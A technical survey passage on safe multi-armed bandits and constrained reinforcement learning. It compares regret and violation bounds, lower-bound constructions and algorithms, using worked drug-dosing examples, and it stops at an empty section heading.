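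The other factor, 1/ρ², comes from exploring under a constraint. Huang and colleagues prove no lower bound for it, and it may be larger than necessary. In a single-step problem, a learner that can play a forbidden action in a fraction ρ of rounds needs only 1/ρ times as many rounds to observe it as often as a learner that can play it in every round.

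## What changes when every single action must be safe?

If every action has to be safe, the learner can't gain new information by randomising between safe and uncertain actions. It may play only certified actions, whose average cost is within the limit under every explanation that still fits the data. Regret is linear if the arms are unrelated, as in the example of the clinic with a fourth dose. To avoid this, the learner needs some structure that links the arms.

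Reward and cost are usually assumed to be linear. An action is a vector x with D components, and its average reward and average cost are θ·x and a·x, for unknown vectors θ and a. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) gives the example of an action that combines D treatments. Under this assumption, an action can be diluted by mixing it with the baseline, and a combination halfway between the two has a cost halfway between theirs. Khezeli and Bitar require each action's reward to stay above a floor that the baseline exceeds. Their algorithm explores by diluting random actions with a known safe one, and its regret is of order √T log T.

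### How the certified region grows

Suppose a clinic combines two drugs, each in any amount from 0 to 1 full dose. The side-effect score is 0.4 times the amount of drug 1 plus 0.1 times the amount of drug 2, and it must not exceed 0.2. The clinic doesn't know the two coefficients, but it knows that they form a vector of length at most 1. At first, it can therefore certify as safe only the combinations within distance 0.2 of no treatment, which form a quarter of a disc.

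The clinic gives 10,000 patients 0.2 of drug 1 alone and another 10,000 patients 0.2 of drug 2 alone. If the noise has standard deviation 1, each estimated coefficient has a standard error of 0.05. Suppose the estimates are exactly right and the clinic allows for two standard errors.

| Combination | Certified at first | Certified after 20,000 patients | Truly safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug 1 alone | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
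| Equal amounts of both | 0.14 of each | 0.31 of each | 0.40 of each |
| Drug 2 alone | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The region has grown most towards drug 2, which has milder side effects. Suppose the benefit is 0.4 times the amount of drug 1 plus 0.5 times the amount of drug 2. The best safe combination is then a full dose of drug 2 with a quarter dose of drug 1, which gives a benefit of 0.6. The best certified combination is a full dose of drug 2 alone, which gives 0.5.

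If the clinic gives that to 10,000 more patients, it learns the second coefficient so precisely that it can certify that adding 0.18 of drug 1 is safe. The benefit rises to 0.57, although the clinic has learned nothing more about drug 1. Moradipari and colleagues point out that the learner needs to expand the region only towards the best action.

### Where T^(2/3) comes from

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, give the learner less feedback. It observes each action's reward but never its cost. The cost depends on the same unknown vector as the reward, through a known transformation, so the learner has to infer costs from rewards.

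Amani and colleagues' algorithm, Safe-LUCB, first plays random actions from the initial safe region for T′ rounds, then plays the certified action with the highest plausible reward. The required length of the first phase depends on the slack of the *best* safe action, which they call the safety gap. This differs from d, the slack of the baseline, and from ρ, the largest slack of any action. In the two-drug example, d and ρ are both 0.2 because giving no treatment has the lowest cost, while the safety gap is 0 because the best combination lies on the limit.

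If the safety gap is positive and the learner knows a lower bound on it, a first phase of order (log T)/gap² rounds is enough to certify that the best action is safe. Safe-LUCB then behaves like an ordinary linear bandit algorithm, with regret of order √T.

A certification phase like this is also unavoidable in a related problem, where the learner picks up to K items whose total variance must stay below a limit. *Probably Anytime-Safe Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2023) shows this for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T. They must certify the best set before playing it, and they lose at least some amount Δ in each round until then. If the best set has slack v, the total loss is at least of order KΔ ln(1/δ)/v².

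With a safety gap of zero, the learner can never certify that the best action is safe. After a first phase of T′ rounds, the region it has certified as safe falls short of the true safe region by about 1/√T′, and each later round may add that much regret. Total regret over T rounds is therefore of order T′ + T/√T′. For a million rounds, this is about 32,600 with T′ = 1,000, 20,000 with T′ = 10,000, and 103,000 with T′ = 100,000. The best choice of T′ is of order T^(2/3), and so is the resulting regret.

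The proof doesn't use anything the algorithm learns about the boundary after the first phase. Amani and colleagues say the effect of this later learning is hard to bound because the later actions depend on each other. They left open whether a better rate than T^(2/3) is possible.

### Why seeing the cost matters

That is not the case with their feedback, and the two-problem method shows why. Suppose an action consists of two settings, u and v, each between −1 and 1. The reward is pu + qv, and the cost is qu, with a limit of 0.25. The learner observes only the reward, with normal noise of standard deviation 1.

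| | p | q | Largest safe u | Reward at u = 0.5, v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5000 | 0.75 |
| Problem 2 | 0.486 | 0.507 | 0.4931 | 0.75 |

The best action in problem 1 is u = 0.5, v = 1. It is slightly unsafe in problem 2, but its reward is the same in both problems, so playing it never reveals which problem the learner is in. Suppose a learner plays a million rounds, satisfies the constraint in every round with probability at least 99%, and has an expected regret of at most 1,650 in problem 1. Regret here counts only rounds with a loss, so unsafe rounds can't lower it.

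1. Any safe action that helps to tell the problems apart also loses reward in problem 1. Its divergence is at most 0.000294 times that loss. The action u = −1, v = 1 reaches this ratio, with a divergence of 0.00022 and a loss of 0.75.
2. The total divergence is therefore at most 0.000294 × 1,650 = 0.485. By Pinsker's inequality, no event's probability differs between the problems by more than 0.493.
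3. In problem 2, the learner keeps u at or below 0.4931 in every round with probability at least 99%. It must then do the same in problem 1 with probability at least 49%.
4. In problem 1, this loses at least 0.00345 per round, or 3,450 in total. The expected regret is at least 0.49 × 3,450, or about 1,690, which contradicts the assumption.

An unsafe action could also reveal the difference between the two problems, but the comparison can stop at the first unsafe action, as it did for the swapped costs. If the difference shrinks like T^(−1/3), the same steps give a lower bound on regret of order T^(2/3) for every large T. Both problems satisfy the assumptions of Amani and colleagues, so Safe-LUCB has the best possible worst-case rate up to logarithmic factors.

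The exponent therefore results from missing feedback as well as from safety. If the learner could also observe the cost, with the same noise, it could learn where the limit is by playing u = 0.5, v = 1, without sacrificing reward. The costs of this action in the two problems differ by 0.0035, which is 3.5 standard errors after a million rounds.

Reward-only feedback also has an easy case, where the constraint caps the loss itself and doing nothing has zero loss. The best action is then at least as far below the cap as doing nothing is, so the safety gap is positive and the rate is √T.

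### Diluting instead of randomising

A learner that observes costs can achieve √T regret if the action set is star-shaped around the baseline, meaning that it contains the whole line segment from the baseline to any other action in the set. Every convex set that includes the baseline has this property, but a star-shaped set needn't be convex. For example, if a clinic can give any amount of one drug but can't combine drugs, its action set is a set of spokes, one for each drug. So even a clinic with otherwise unrelated drugs can explore safely if it can dilute each of them and costs scale with the amount.

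For such sets, Pacchiano and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

(1 + (1 − r₀)/d) D√T,

up to logarithms, where r₀ is again the baseline's reward. Their algorithm, LC-LUCB, plays the certified action with the highest reward estimate, after widening the reward intervals by the same factor as OPB.

The factor also has the same origin. Suppose the best action costs exactly 0.50, the limit. If the estimate of its cost is 0.01 too high and the interval adds another 0.01, the upper bound is 0.52. With a baseline slack of 0.05, the learner can certify a blend that is 29% baseline, the same share that the mixing rule required for the standard dose. If the best action's reward exceeds the baseline's by 0.3, the blend loses 0.086. That loss is 2 × 0.3/0.05 = 12 times the blend's remaining uncertainty of 0.71 × 0.01. Widening the reward intervals by this multiple makes up for the loss. Since the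 learner doesn't know the difference of 0.3, LC-LUCB uses 1 − r₀ instead.

However, diluting gives less information than randomising. In the earlier two problems with swapped costs, with d = 0.001 and ρ = 0.1, the learner may give the two uncertain actions at most 1/51 of the weight. If it randomises, it gets a full-strength observation once in 51 rounds. If it dilutes, every observation has 1/51 of the signal with the same noise, and so about 1/2,600 of the information. The learner needs as much information as roughly 24 full-strength trials provide, which would take about 1,200 rounds with randomising and 62,000 with diluting.

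In general, a full-strength trial gives about as much information as (ρ/d)² diluted ones, and the learner needs on the order of 1/ρ² full-strength trials. The two-problem argument then gives a start-up cost of order 1/d², however large ρ is. Randomising would reduce this to order 1/(dρ). The √T/ρ lower bound of Zuo and Stradi also holds here if their three actions become the corners of a triangle and a point's weights on those corners replace the probabilities of playing the actions.

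Less noise would shorten the start-up. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) studies quantum feedback, which can reduce the number of observations needed to measure an average to within ε from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. It proves that a learner with a known baseline of slack d and reward gap Δ₀ still incurs regret of order Δ₀ times the smaller of T and 1/d, even in two dimensions and when the learner knows d exactly.

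### Directions and corners

If an action has positive reward, scaling it up increases the reward, so the best action goes as far as it can in its direction. The learner therefore has to find a direction and then how far it can go. In *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023) separate these decisions with an algorithm called ROFUL. It picks the most promising action that may be safe, then scales it back until it is certainly safe. With the origin as baseline, its regret is of order D√T/d.

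If the best action beats every safe action in any other direction by at least a known Δ, a version of ROFUL can do better. It settles on the right direction after a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically in T, and the bound improves to order D²/(d²Δ) + √T/d. For D = 10, d = 0.5, Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the bound falls from 20,000 to 6,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The √T/d term comes from learning how far to go in that direction, which is a one-dimensional problem.

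For a set of spokes, a second algorithm has a regret bound of order √(DT)/d². This is smaller than ROFUL's bound when d is above 1/√D and the number of spokes is far below 2^D. In the paper's ten-dimensional simulation, ROFUL still had lower regret.

*The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set* (2023), by the same three authors, studies safe regions of other shapes. Here the learner observes a response vector that must lie in a known region. Since the learner can predict the response only to within some error r, it must aim for points at least r from the boundary. These points form a smaller region, and the paper defines the sharpness of the original region as the greatest distance from any of its points to the smaller one.

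With r = 0.1, the sharpness of a disc is 0.1. The sharpness of a square is 0.14, because the corners are harder to approach, and a corner of 30 degrees raises it to 0.39. For all convex regions with an interior, sharpness grows at most in proportion to r, and an explore-first algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3). If the region narrows to a cusp, like the space between the curves y = x² and y = −x², sharpness is about √r, and the same calculation gives regret of order T^(4/5). A disc with a single line sticking out is worse still, because no ball centred on the line fits inside the region, so the learner can't certify the line's tip at any precision above zero.

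This T^(2/3) upper bound can be improved for linear rewards. Hutchinson and colleagues extend ROFUL to convex regions that contain a ball around the response to doing nothing, and the regret is again of order √T if the action set is star-shaped.

### Hard and soft limits

*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) compares what is achievable with and without a known safe action. The table omits logarithms and uses F for 1 + Δ₀/d, where Δ₀ is the baseline's reward gap.

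| Algorithm | What the learner needs | Regret | Violation | Computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier optimistic methods | Known safe action | F·D√T | 0 | NP-hard |
| S-COLTS | Known safe action | F·√(D³T) | 0 | Linear programs |
| DOSS | Any feasible action | D√T | D√T | NP-hard |
| R-COLTS | Any feasible action | √(D³T) | √(D³T) | Linear programs |

With Δ₀ = 0.3 and d = 0.05, F is 7, so the hard constraint makes the regret bound seven times as large. Avoiding the NP-hard step costs another factor of √D, about 3 in ten dimensions. (The linear programs are over the unknown constraints; the known action set may add its own.)

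The COLTS algorithms replace confidence sets with random noise. Each round they draw one random vector, add it to the estimated rewards and subtract it from the estimated constraint values, so noise that makes an action look better also makes it look safer. With at least a constant probability, the best action then looks feasible and at least as good as it really is. S-COLTS mixes the chosen action with the baseline to make it safe. R-COLTS draws the noise several times and plays the most promising of the resulting actions without mixing in the baseline.

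Even under a soft constraint, the larger of regret and violation must be at least of order √T, according to a lower bound that Gangrade and Saligrama cite from *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022). The learner can't locate the boundary exactly, so it either stops short and loses reward or goes too far and violates the constraint. With finitely many actions, it doesn't need to locate the boundary exactly. If every suboptimal action loses at least Δ and every unsafe one exceeds the limit by at least Σ, regret is at most of order (log² T)/Δ and violation at most of order (log² T)/Σ.

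*Safety by Design* (2026) requires the cost that actually occurs, not just its average, to stay below the limit with high probability. Both the average cost and the noise scale with the size of the action, so doing nothing is always safe and the learner needs no other baseline. Suppose an action of size x has an average cost of 0.2x and noise with standard deviation 0.1x, and the cost may exceed a limit of 0.3 with probability at most 1%. A limit on the average alone would allow x up to 1.5. A learner that knows the noise is normal can use x up to about 0.69. One that knows only that the noise is sub-Gaussian (a standard bound on how heavy the tails can be) must keep x below about 0.60.

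### A limit at every step of an episode

In a CMDP, a constraint on each action applies at every step. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, assume only that every state has some safe action, and the learner doesn't know which actions are safe. In their setting, rewards and transition probabilities are linear in D known features of the state and action.

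The LSVI-AE algorithm uses optimistic estimates of both rewards and costs. It picks the action with the highest estimated reward after subtracting a penalty for estimated excess cost, and in episode k the penalty is at least k per unit. Optimistic cost estimates never make a safe action look unsafe, so safe actions have no penalty. An episode's reward is at most H, so the algorithm can't pick an action with an estimated excess above H/k, because its penalty would be more than H. These excesses add up to order H² log T over T episodes, and the rest of the violation comes from errors in the cost estimates.

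| | LSVI-AE | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | √(D³H⁴T) | D√(H³T) |
| Violation, linear costs | H√(DT) | √(HT) |

In both rows, the upper bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of √(DH), which is 10 when D = H = 10. The upper bound's dependence on T is optimal.

Unlike the lower bound of Xiong and colleagues, this one applies even to learners with high regret. Even a learner that ignores rewards can be forced to violate the constraint. Suppose one of two actions exceeds the limit by 1/(4√T) and the other is below it by the same amount. With noise of variance 1, T rounds are too few to tell reliably which action is unsafe. In at least one of the two possible cases, the expected total violation is therefore at least 3√T/32.

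Wei and colleagues tested LSVI-AE on a 10 × 10 grid with hazards, over 1,000 episodes of 15 steps. It achieved reward comparable to that of an algorithm that ignores the constraint, but violated the constraint far less. A version with a conventional multiplier, which lets safe steps offset unsafe ones, learned little.

To avoid all violations, the learner needs to know where it can safely go. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) assumes a known safe subgraph, which is a set of transitions that are all safe. It also assumes star-shaped action sets and smooth rewards and transitions. In their comparison, Wei and colleagues list the algorithm's regret bound as order D^(3/2)H³√T divided by a safety margin.

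Shi and colleagues also prove two lower bounds, DH√T/(8√2) and H/(24m²), where m is a safety margin in the hard problem they construct. The second adapts the inverse-square bound for bandits, with an extra factor of H because the difficult choice comes at the first step and affects the reward of the whole episode. With D = H = 10, m = 0.05 and T = 10,000 episodes, the bounds are about 884 and 167. The upper bound is larger than the first by at least a factor of H²√D, or about 316, so "near-optimal" refers mainly to the growth in T.

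### Costs that are smooth rather than linear

Safe Bayesian optimisation assumes smoothness instead of linearity. It models the unknown functions as Gaussian processes, under which nearby actions tend to have similar values, and the learner works outwards from a few actions known to be safe. StageOpt, the algorithm in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018), first expands the region certified as safe and then looks for the best action inside it.

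StageOpt's guarantee covers only the reachable region. Suppose actions from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1 are safe, those in between are unsafe, and the learner starts at 0.2. If the learner can't use smoothness to certify any action beyond the gap as safe, StageOpt can do no better than the best action up to 0.4. If the best safe action overall is at 0.8, the learner's regret against it grows linearly, by the same argument as in the theorem of Sridharan and Yoo.

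The theorems for StageOpt bound the number of samples needed to get close to that regional optimum, not the reward lost on the way. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) proved the first regret bounds for this setting that grow more slowly than T, again using an algorithm that learns the safe region before optimising. According to *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, work on this setting typically assumes that the best action has slack, which excludes the case where Safe-LUCB's regret grew like T^(2/3). Linear functions are a special case of these models, so the lower bounds for linear costs also apply to any method that must handle linear functions.

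## Which features of a particular problem set its cost?

Worst-case bounds describe the hardest problem in a class, and a particular problem can be much easier. Suppose two clinics each have 10,000 patients, a limit of 0.50 on the average cost, and a low dose with cost 0.30. The Slater margin is 0.20 in both, so the worst-case rate √T/ρ is 500 in both. In the first clinic, the low dose relieves 20% of patients and the high dose 90%, as before. In the second, the low dose relieves 65% and the high dose still relieves 90%. To allow for the same uncertainty about the high dose's cost, both clinics must move the same number of patients to the low dose. Each move loses an average of 0.70 recoveries in the first clinic and 0.25 in the second.

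### How good the baseline is

Genalti and colleagues put this difference into a lower bound for bandits with a hard constraint, adversarial losses and random costs. Their learner starts from the strategy with the largest slack, so d equals ρ. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe the losses:

- ω is an upper limit on the best feasible strategy's average loss per round.
- Δ is an upper limit on the typical difference between the baseline's loss and that strategy's loss. To compute it, square the difference in each round, average over the rounds and take the square root.

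For every algorithm there is a sequence of losses within these limits on which its expected regret is at least of order

√(ωT) + Δ√T/ρ.

The first term is the price of ordinary learning and the second is the price of safety. The proof uses four problems with the same three actions. For T = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, one version is:

| Problem | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of baseline | Cost of A and B | Cost of baseline |
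|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | 0.3 | 0.5017 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.1000 | 0.1005 | 0.3 | 0.5000 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1005 | 0.1000 | 0.3 | 0.5000 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1005 | 0.1005 | 0.3 | 0.5000 | 0.4 |

1. Problem 1 forces some mixing, as in the proof of the √T/ρ bound. A safe learner must give the baseline a probability of at least 1.6% in every round, or about 164 rounds in total.
2. The data hardly reveal the difference in cost, so with probability at least 3/4 − δ the learner plays the baseline just as often in problems 2 and 3. Each of these rounds loses 0.2, or about 33 in total.
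3. Problems 2 and 3 differ only in whether A or B is better. Problem 4 treats the two alike and serves as a reference. Its data are so close to those of problems 2 and 3 that the learner can do little better than guess, and guessing loses about 2.5.

If the baseline's loss were 0.12, the forced rounds would lose about 3 instead of 33. A nearly optimal baseline therefore makes the safety term small, even if ρ is small. The ordinary term shrinks when the best strategy rarely has a loss, because rare events vary less. Detecting a difference of 0.01 between two loss rates takes about a thirteenth as many observations when the rates are near 0.02 as when they are near 0.5.

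With the low dose as the baseline, Δ/ρ, the number of recoveries lost per unit of safety buffer, is 2.3 in the first clinic and 0.83 in the second. The regret bounds that Gangrade and Saligrama list for linear costs contain the same ratio, in the factor 1 + Δ₀/d. With adversarial losses, however, a baseline can have the same total loss as the best strategy and still have a large Δ. If it is worse by 0.5 in half the rounds and better by 0.5 in the others, Δ is 0.5.

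The algorithm that Genalti and colleagues propose, SOLB, mixes in the baseline by the same rule as S-OPS. Its regret bound is of order

KΔ√T/ρ + √(KωT)/ρ.

The dependence on Δ, ω and T matches the lower bound, but the ordinary term has an extra factor of 1/ρ. As with S-OPS, this factor arises because the learner doesn't observe some of the candidate's losses. Genalti and colleagues conjecture that a better analysis would remove it. Their proof assumes the lowest possible rate of observation in every round, although the learner needs the baseline less over time.

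Their stated bound also omits a term of order K/ρ⁶ that appears in the proof. With the proof's constant and ρ = 0.1, this term is about 55 billion per action, so the two terms above describe the guarantee only for extremely long runs. The identity that Zuo and Stradi used to improve the analysis of S-OPS should remove this term here too and reduce the factor K in the safety term to √K.

Their version for soft constraints, COLB, skips the mixing and has regret of order √(KωT) and violation of order √(KT).

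### How hard it is to rule out an unsafe action

In a CMDP with a limit on every action, the learner also has to find out which actions are unsafe. An action can be unsafe because its own average cost c exceeds the threshold τ, or because it may lead to a state with no safe action. In their paper on such step-wise constraints, Zuo and colleagues define the complexity κ of ruling out an unsafe action as follows:

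- If c exceeds τ, κ = 1/(c − τ)².
- Otherwise, κ is the complexity of a dangerous next state divided by the probability of reaching it. If there are several such states, the smallest result counts.

The complexity of a dangerous state is the sum of κ over all its actions, because the learner has to rule out every one.

Suppose a state has a single action, which exceeds the threshold by 0.1. Ruling out that action takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 trials. If an otherwise harmless action leads to this state with probability 0.01, ruling out that earlier action takes on the order of 100/0.01 = 10,000 trials. With three such actions in the dangerous state, it would take on the order of 30,000. Another 1% chance earlier in the sequence would multiply the number of trials by 100 again.

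Zuo and colleagues prove that, for some tree-shaped problems, no method can do better than order κ. In the example with 10,000 trials, with a threshold of 0.5, the dangerous action has a cost of 0.6, or 0.4 under the alternative.

1. The learner should rule out the earlier action with probability at least 99% if the cost is 0.6, and with probability at most 1% if it is 0.4. The total divergence between the two cases must then be at least that between coins that land heads 99% and 1% of the time, which is 4.5.
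2. Each observation of the cost has a divergence of 0.081, so the learner needs at least 56 observations on average.
3. Only one trial in a hundred reaches the dangerous state. The learner therefore needs at least 5,500 trials of the earlier action.

The definition can overstate the difficulty when an action is unsafe for both reasons. An action that exceeds the threshold by 0.001 has κ = 1,000,000, even if it always leads to a state that the learner could rule out after 100 trials.

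### Variance and identification in one bound

Adding up κ over all unsafe actions in states that a safe policy can reach gives the safety identification complexity, C. The lower bound on regret that Zuo and colleagues prove combines it with the randomness of rewards:

√(SAHTv) + √(SAH·min(T, Γ)).

T is the number of episodes, v is, up to a constant factor, the largest variance of an episode's total reward under any safe policy, and Γ is of the same order as C. For every algorithm, there is a problem with these values on which its expected regret is at least of this order. The first term is the regret from learning which safe actions earn the most reward, and the second is the regret from finding out which actions are safe.

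Their algorithm, Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration (SVAE), treats an action as safe until its observed costs or next states rule it out. It then plans optimistically among the remaining actions, and explores less where observed rewards and future values vary little. It doesn't apply the same shortcut to costs, because a run of identical low costs may only mean that a rare high cost has yet to occur. Up to logarithms, its regret is at most of order

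√(SAHTv) + S√(AH³·min(T, C)) + S²AH².

The first term matches the lower bound but can be smaller if the learner encounters little randomness before its first unsafe action in each episode. The second term is H√S times its counterpart. If every safe policy has a fixed total reward, v is 0 and regret eventually grows only logarithmically.

The lower bound gives little information about small cost excesses. It requires Γ to be at most SAH/64, so its second term can't exceed SAH/8. Every unsafe action in the hard problems exceeds the threshold by 1/2, so the difficulty comes from the number of actions rather than from small excesses.

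For example, one hard problem with 20 states, five actions and 128 steps has six decision points, each with one safe action. C is 6 × 4 × 4 = 96. On average the learner makes two wrong choices at each point before it finds the safe action, and it loses about 1.7 each time, for a total of about 20. Without constants, the second term of SVAE's bound is about 630,000 and the third is 33 million. An episode's reward can't exceed 128, so for the first 256,000 episodes the bound is larger than any regret the learner could have.

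### Constraints that make learning easier

The variance v covers only safe policies, so a constraint can lower it by forbidding actions with random consequences. Zuo and colleagues illustrate this with problems that differ in their costs but not in their rewards or transitions. For example, a 16-step episode consists of eight two-step blocks. In each block, the costs determine whether safe policies pass through a random branch, which leads with equal probability to one of two states whose future rewards differ by 1.

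With b such branches, the total reward of every safe policy has variance b/4, so eight branches give a variance of 2. If the costs close six of the eight, the variance falls to 0.5 and the first term of the regret bound halves. If they close all eight, the term disappears.

A constraint can have the same effect without closing a branch, by forbidding the action that made one of the two states more valuable. Both states then have the same future reward, so it no longer matters which one the learner reaches. In general, random transitions add at most BD²/4 to the variance, where B is the largest number of random transitions on any safe path and D is the largest difference in future reward between possible next states.

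The learner still has to discover which branches the constraint rules out. A 1% chance of reaching a dangerous state adds almost nothing to the variance of rewards, but in the earlier example it raised the number of trials from 100 to 10,000.

### When every other arm is clearly worse

For fixed, finite sets of arms, regret can grow as slowly as log T. In *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) compare the learner with the best single safe arm instead of the best lottery. They object that a lottery may give an unsafe treatment to a large share of patients, two thirds of them in the original clinic, for example.

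Each arm has two gaps, the reward it loses relative to the best safe arm and the amount by which it exceeds the cost limit. Either can be zero. A round's loss is the larger gap, so a high reward can't make up for excess cost. The learner has no baseline and is allowed to try unsafe arms. Like OptCMDP, its algorithm picks the option that looks best among those that might be safe.

The learner can rule out an arm once the data show that it is either unsafe or worse than the best safe arm. This takes about (ln T)/D plays, where D is the larger of two KL divergences: one between the arm's reward and the best safe reward, and one between its cost and the limit.

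In the clinic, the standard dose is the best single safe arm. The low dose has a reward gap of 0.2 and D = 0.092, and the high dose has a cost gap of 0.1 and D = 0.020. Over 10,000 patients, the clinic gives the low dose about 100 times and the high dose about 460 times, for a total loss of about 66. Over a million patients, the loss rises only to about 99. These figures leave out terms that grow more slowly than ln T.

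Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound for independent rewards and costs that matches the upper bound, except that its denominator is the sum of the two divergences. For an arm that is both unsafe and inferior, the upper bound can therefore be up to twice the lower bound.

One simulated trial uses published data on a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. With a limit of 21% on infections, 75 mg is the best safe dose. The last column applies the formula to 50,000 patients.

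| Dose | Share of patients who respond | Share with an infection | Limit on times given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 36.0% | 16.0% | 450 |
| 25 mg | 34.0% | 25.9% | 320 |
| 75 mg | 46.9% | 18.4% | Best safe dose |
| 150 mg | 46.5% | 20.9% | None within 50,000 |
| 300 mg | 53.7% | 29.3% | 570 |

The 150 mg dose is safe and almost as good as the best one. Ruling it out as the best dose would take about 340,000 patients, and it contributes about 1,350 lost responses to the logarithmic bound. But a clinic that gave this dose to all 50,000 patients would lose only 200 responses. This trivial bound, the loss from giving everyone the dose, stays smaller than the logarithmic one until about 400,000 patients, so a logarithmic rate is useful only if the gaps between doses aren't tiny.

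### A limit that the learner has to locate

When actions can vary continuously, large gaps between the main alternatives aren't enough. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022), an early version of *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes*, gives a one-dimensional example. A clinic chooses an amount x of a drug between 0 and 1. The benefit is x, and the harm, ax, must not exceed 0.25. Giving nothing is clearly worse than giving the best amount, and a full dose is clearly unsafe.

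Now let a be either 0.495 or 0.505, so that the largest safe amount is 0.505 or 0.495, respectively. After 10,000 rounds at x = 0.5, with noise of standard deviation 1, the estimate of a has a standard error of 0.02. This is twice the difference between the two values, so the clinic can't reliably tell them apart. If it stays at 0.5, its total regret is about 50 when a = 0.495, and its total violation is 25 when a = 0.505. Letting the difference between the two values shrink like 1/√T gives the earlier √T lower bound on the larger of regret and violation.

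The learner can still quickly find out *which* limits determine the best action. Suppose the reward is x₁ + 2x₂, the learner knows that x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, and the unknown limit is x₂ ≤ 1/2. The best action is the corner (1, 1/2), with reward 2. Another corner is (1/2, 1/2), with reward 1.5.

If estimates can be wrong by r, the learner may place the second corner as far out as (1/2 + r, 1/2 + r), which has reward 1.5 + 3r. An optimistic learner only plays actions whose true reward is at least 2 − r, so it can confuse the two corners only while 1.5 + 3r ≥ 2 − r, which means r is at least 1/8.

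The algorithm for this setting, DOSLB, therefore soon settles on the right set of limits and from then on errs by exceeding them. Under mild conditions its regret is of order log² T, while its violation is of order √T. If we count only the part of each excess above a fixed tolerance, however small, the violation is also of order log² T.

### Gaps between corners of a CMDP

Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, define a gap for CMDPs using the corners of the region of feasible policies. There are finitely many corners, and one of them is optimal. The gap is the difference in reward between the best corner and the next best. A gap measured over all policies would be zero, because the best policy usually randomises and some other policies are always almost as good. In the clinic, the corners are the low dose alone (reward 0.2),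 the standard dose alone (0.4), the high dose mixed with the standard one (0.567) and the high dose mixed with the low one (0.667), so the gap is 0.1.

Jiang and Ye prove a sample bound of order log²(1/ε)/(gap × ε) for learning with a generative model and a permitted violation of ε, compared with 1/ε² in the worst case. Their algorithm first identifies an optimal corner, then repeatedly solves for it with new data. It adjusts the remaining cost allowance each time, so later solutions compensate for errors in earlier ones.

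This rate can hold only on average over the randomness of the samples. Errors in opposite directions cancel across repeated runs, but the policy returned by a single run may still be off by about 1/√n after n samples. To return a nearly optimal mixture in the clinic with high probability, the learner must estimate the high dose's cost to within about ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε² observations even though the gap is 0.1.

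For problems without constraints, the new bound also has a larger factor, S⁴A/(1 − γ)⁴ instead of the worst-case bound's SA/(1 − γ)³. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and a gap of 0.1, the new bound is smaller only when ε is below 0.00001, even if its logarithms are ignored. Constraints add another factor that depends on how sensitive the best corner is to errors in the data.

### Finding the best safe arm

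A company testing settings for its base stations may accept poor performance during the trial, as long as service never falls below a minimum. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) studies this task. The learner must name a nearly optimal safe arm with high confidence, and every pull must be safe. It can pull an arm at reduced strength, and it knows one strength at which all arms are safe.

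Safe-LinGapE first pulls all arms at this low strength until it can certify higher strengths as safe. It then runs a standard method for finding the best arm at the certified strengths. The first phase accounts for the extra samples that safety adds to the algorithm's sample bound. As with diluted actions, a pull at a fifth of full strength gives only 1/25 of the information that a full-strength pull gives. The first phase has to last longer if the learner must get closer to the optimum.

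The number of extra pulls that safety requires also depends on which arm is the most informative. In one experiment with Safe-LinGapE, two arms have almost equal rewards, and the best way to compare them is to pull a third arm that has no reward and is safe only up to half strength. Safe-LinGapE needed 4,254 pulls on average, all of them safe. Without the safety constraint, the same method needed 1,915, 93.5% of them unsafe. A pull of the third arm at half strength gives a quarter of the information, so the constraint could have raised the number of pulls up to fourfold.

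Shang and colleagues prove no lower bound and say that the right one for this problem is unclear. More recently, Das, Azize and Basu, in *Safely Optimal*, derived two lower bounds for identifying a safe policy at a fixed confidence level when the constraints are linear and unknown. They also show that identifying the optimal safe policy exactly is statistically unstable. In the clinic's lottery, for example, the best share of patients on the high dose is 66.7% if that dose has a cost of 0.600, but 66.4% if the cost is 0.601. No finite number of observations determines the cost exactly, so the learner can only aim for a nearly optimal policy.

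## How close are the best algorithms when there are many states and steps?

The lower bound of Zuo and Stradi settles how regret depends on T, d and ρ, but the hard problems in its proof have only one step and three actions, so it doesn't show how the margins combine with S states, A actions and H steps. The factor 1/ρ could multiply the regret of learning without safety constraints, or it could belong to a separate term that hardly matters in large problems.

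It makes a considerable difference whether the margin adds a separate term or scales the whole regret. Suppose there are 100 states, five actions, 20 steps and one constraint, and the baseline has a slack of 1, the most any policy can have, so d = ρ = 1. Without a constraint, the best possible regret is of order H^1.5·√(SAT), or 2,000√T. Stretching the three-action problem over all 20 steps gives a separate term of order H^1.5·√T/ρ, which adds only about 89√T. If the margin scales the whole regret instead, the unconstrained regret is divided by the slack as a share of the largest possible cost, ρ/H. The result is of order H^2.5·√(SAT)/ρ, or 40,000√T. These figures and the ones below leave out constants and logarithms.

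### From OptPess-LP to DOPE+

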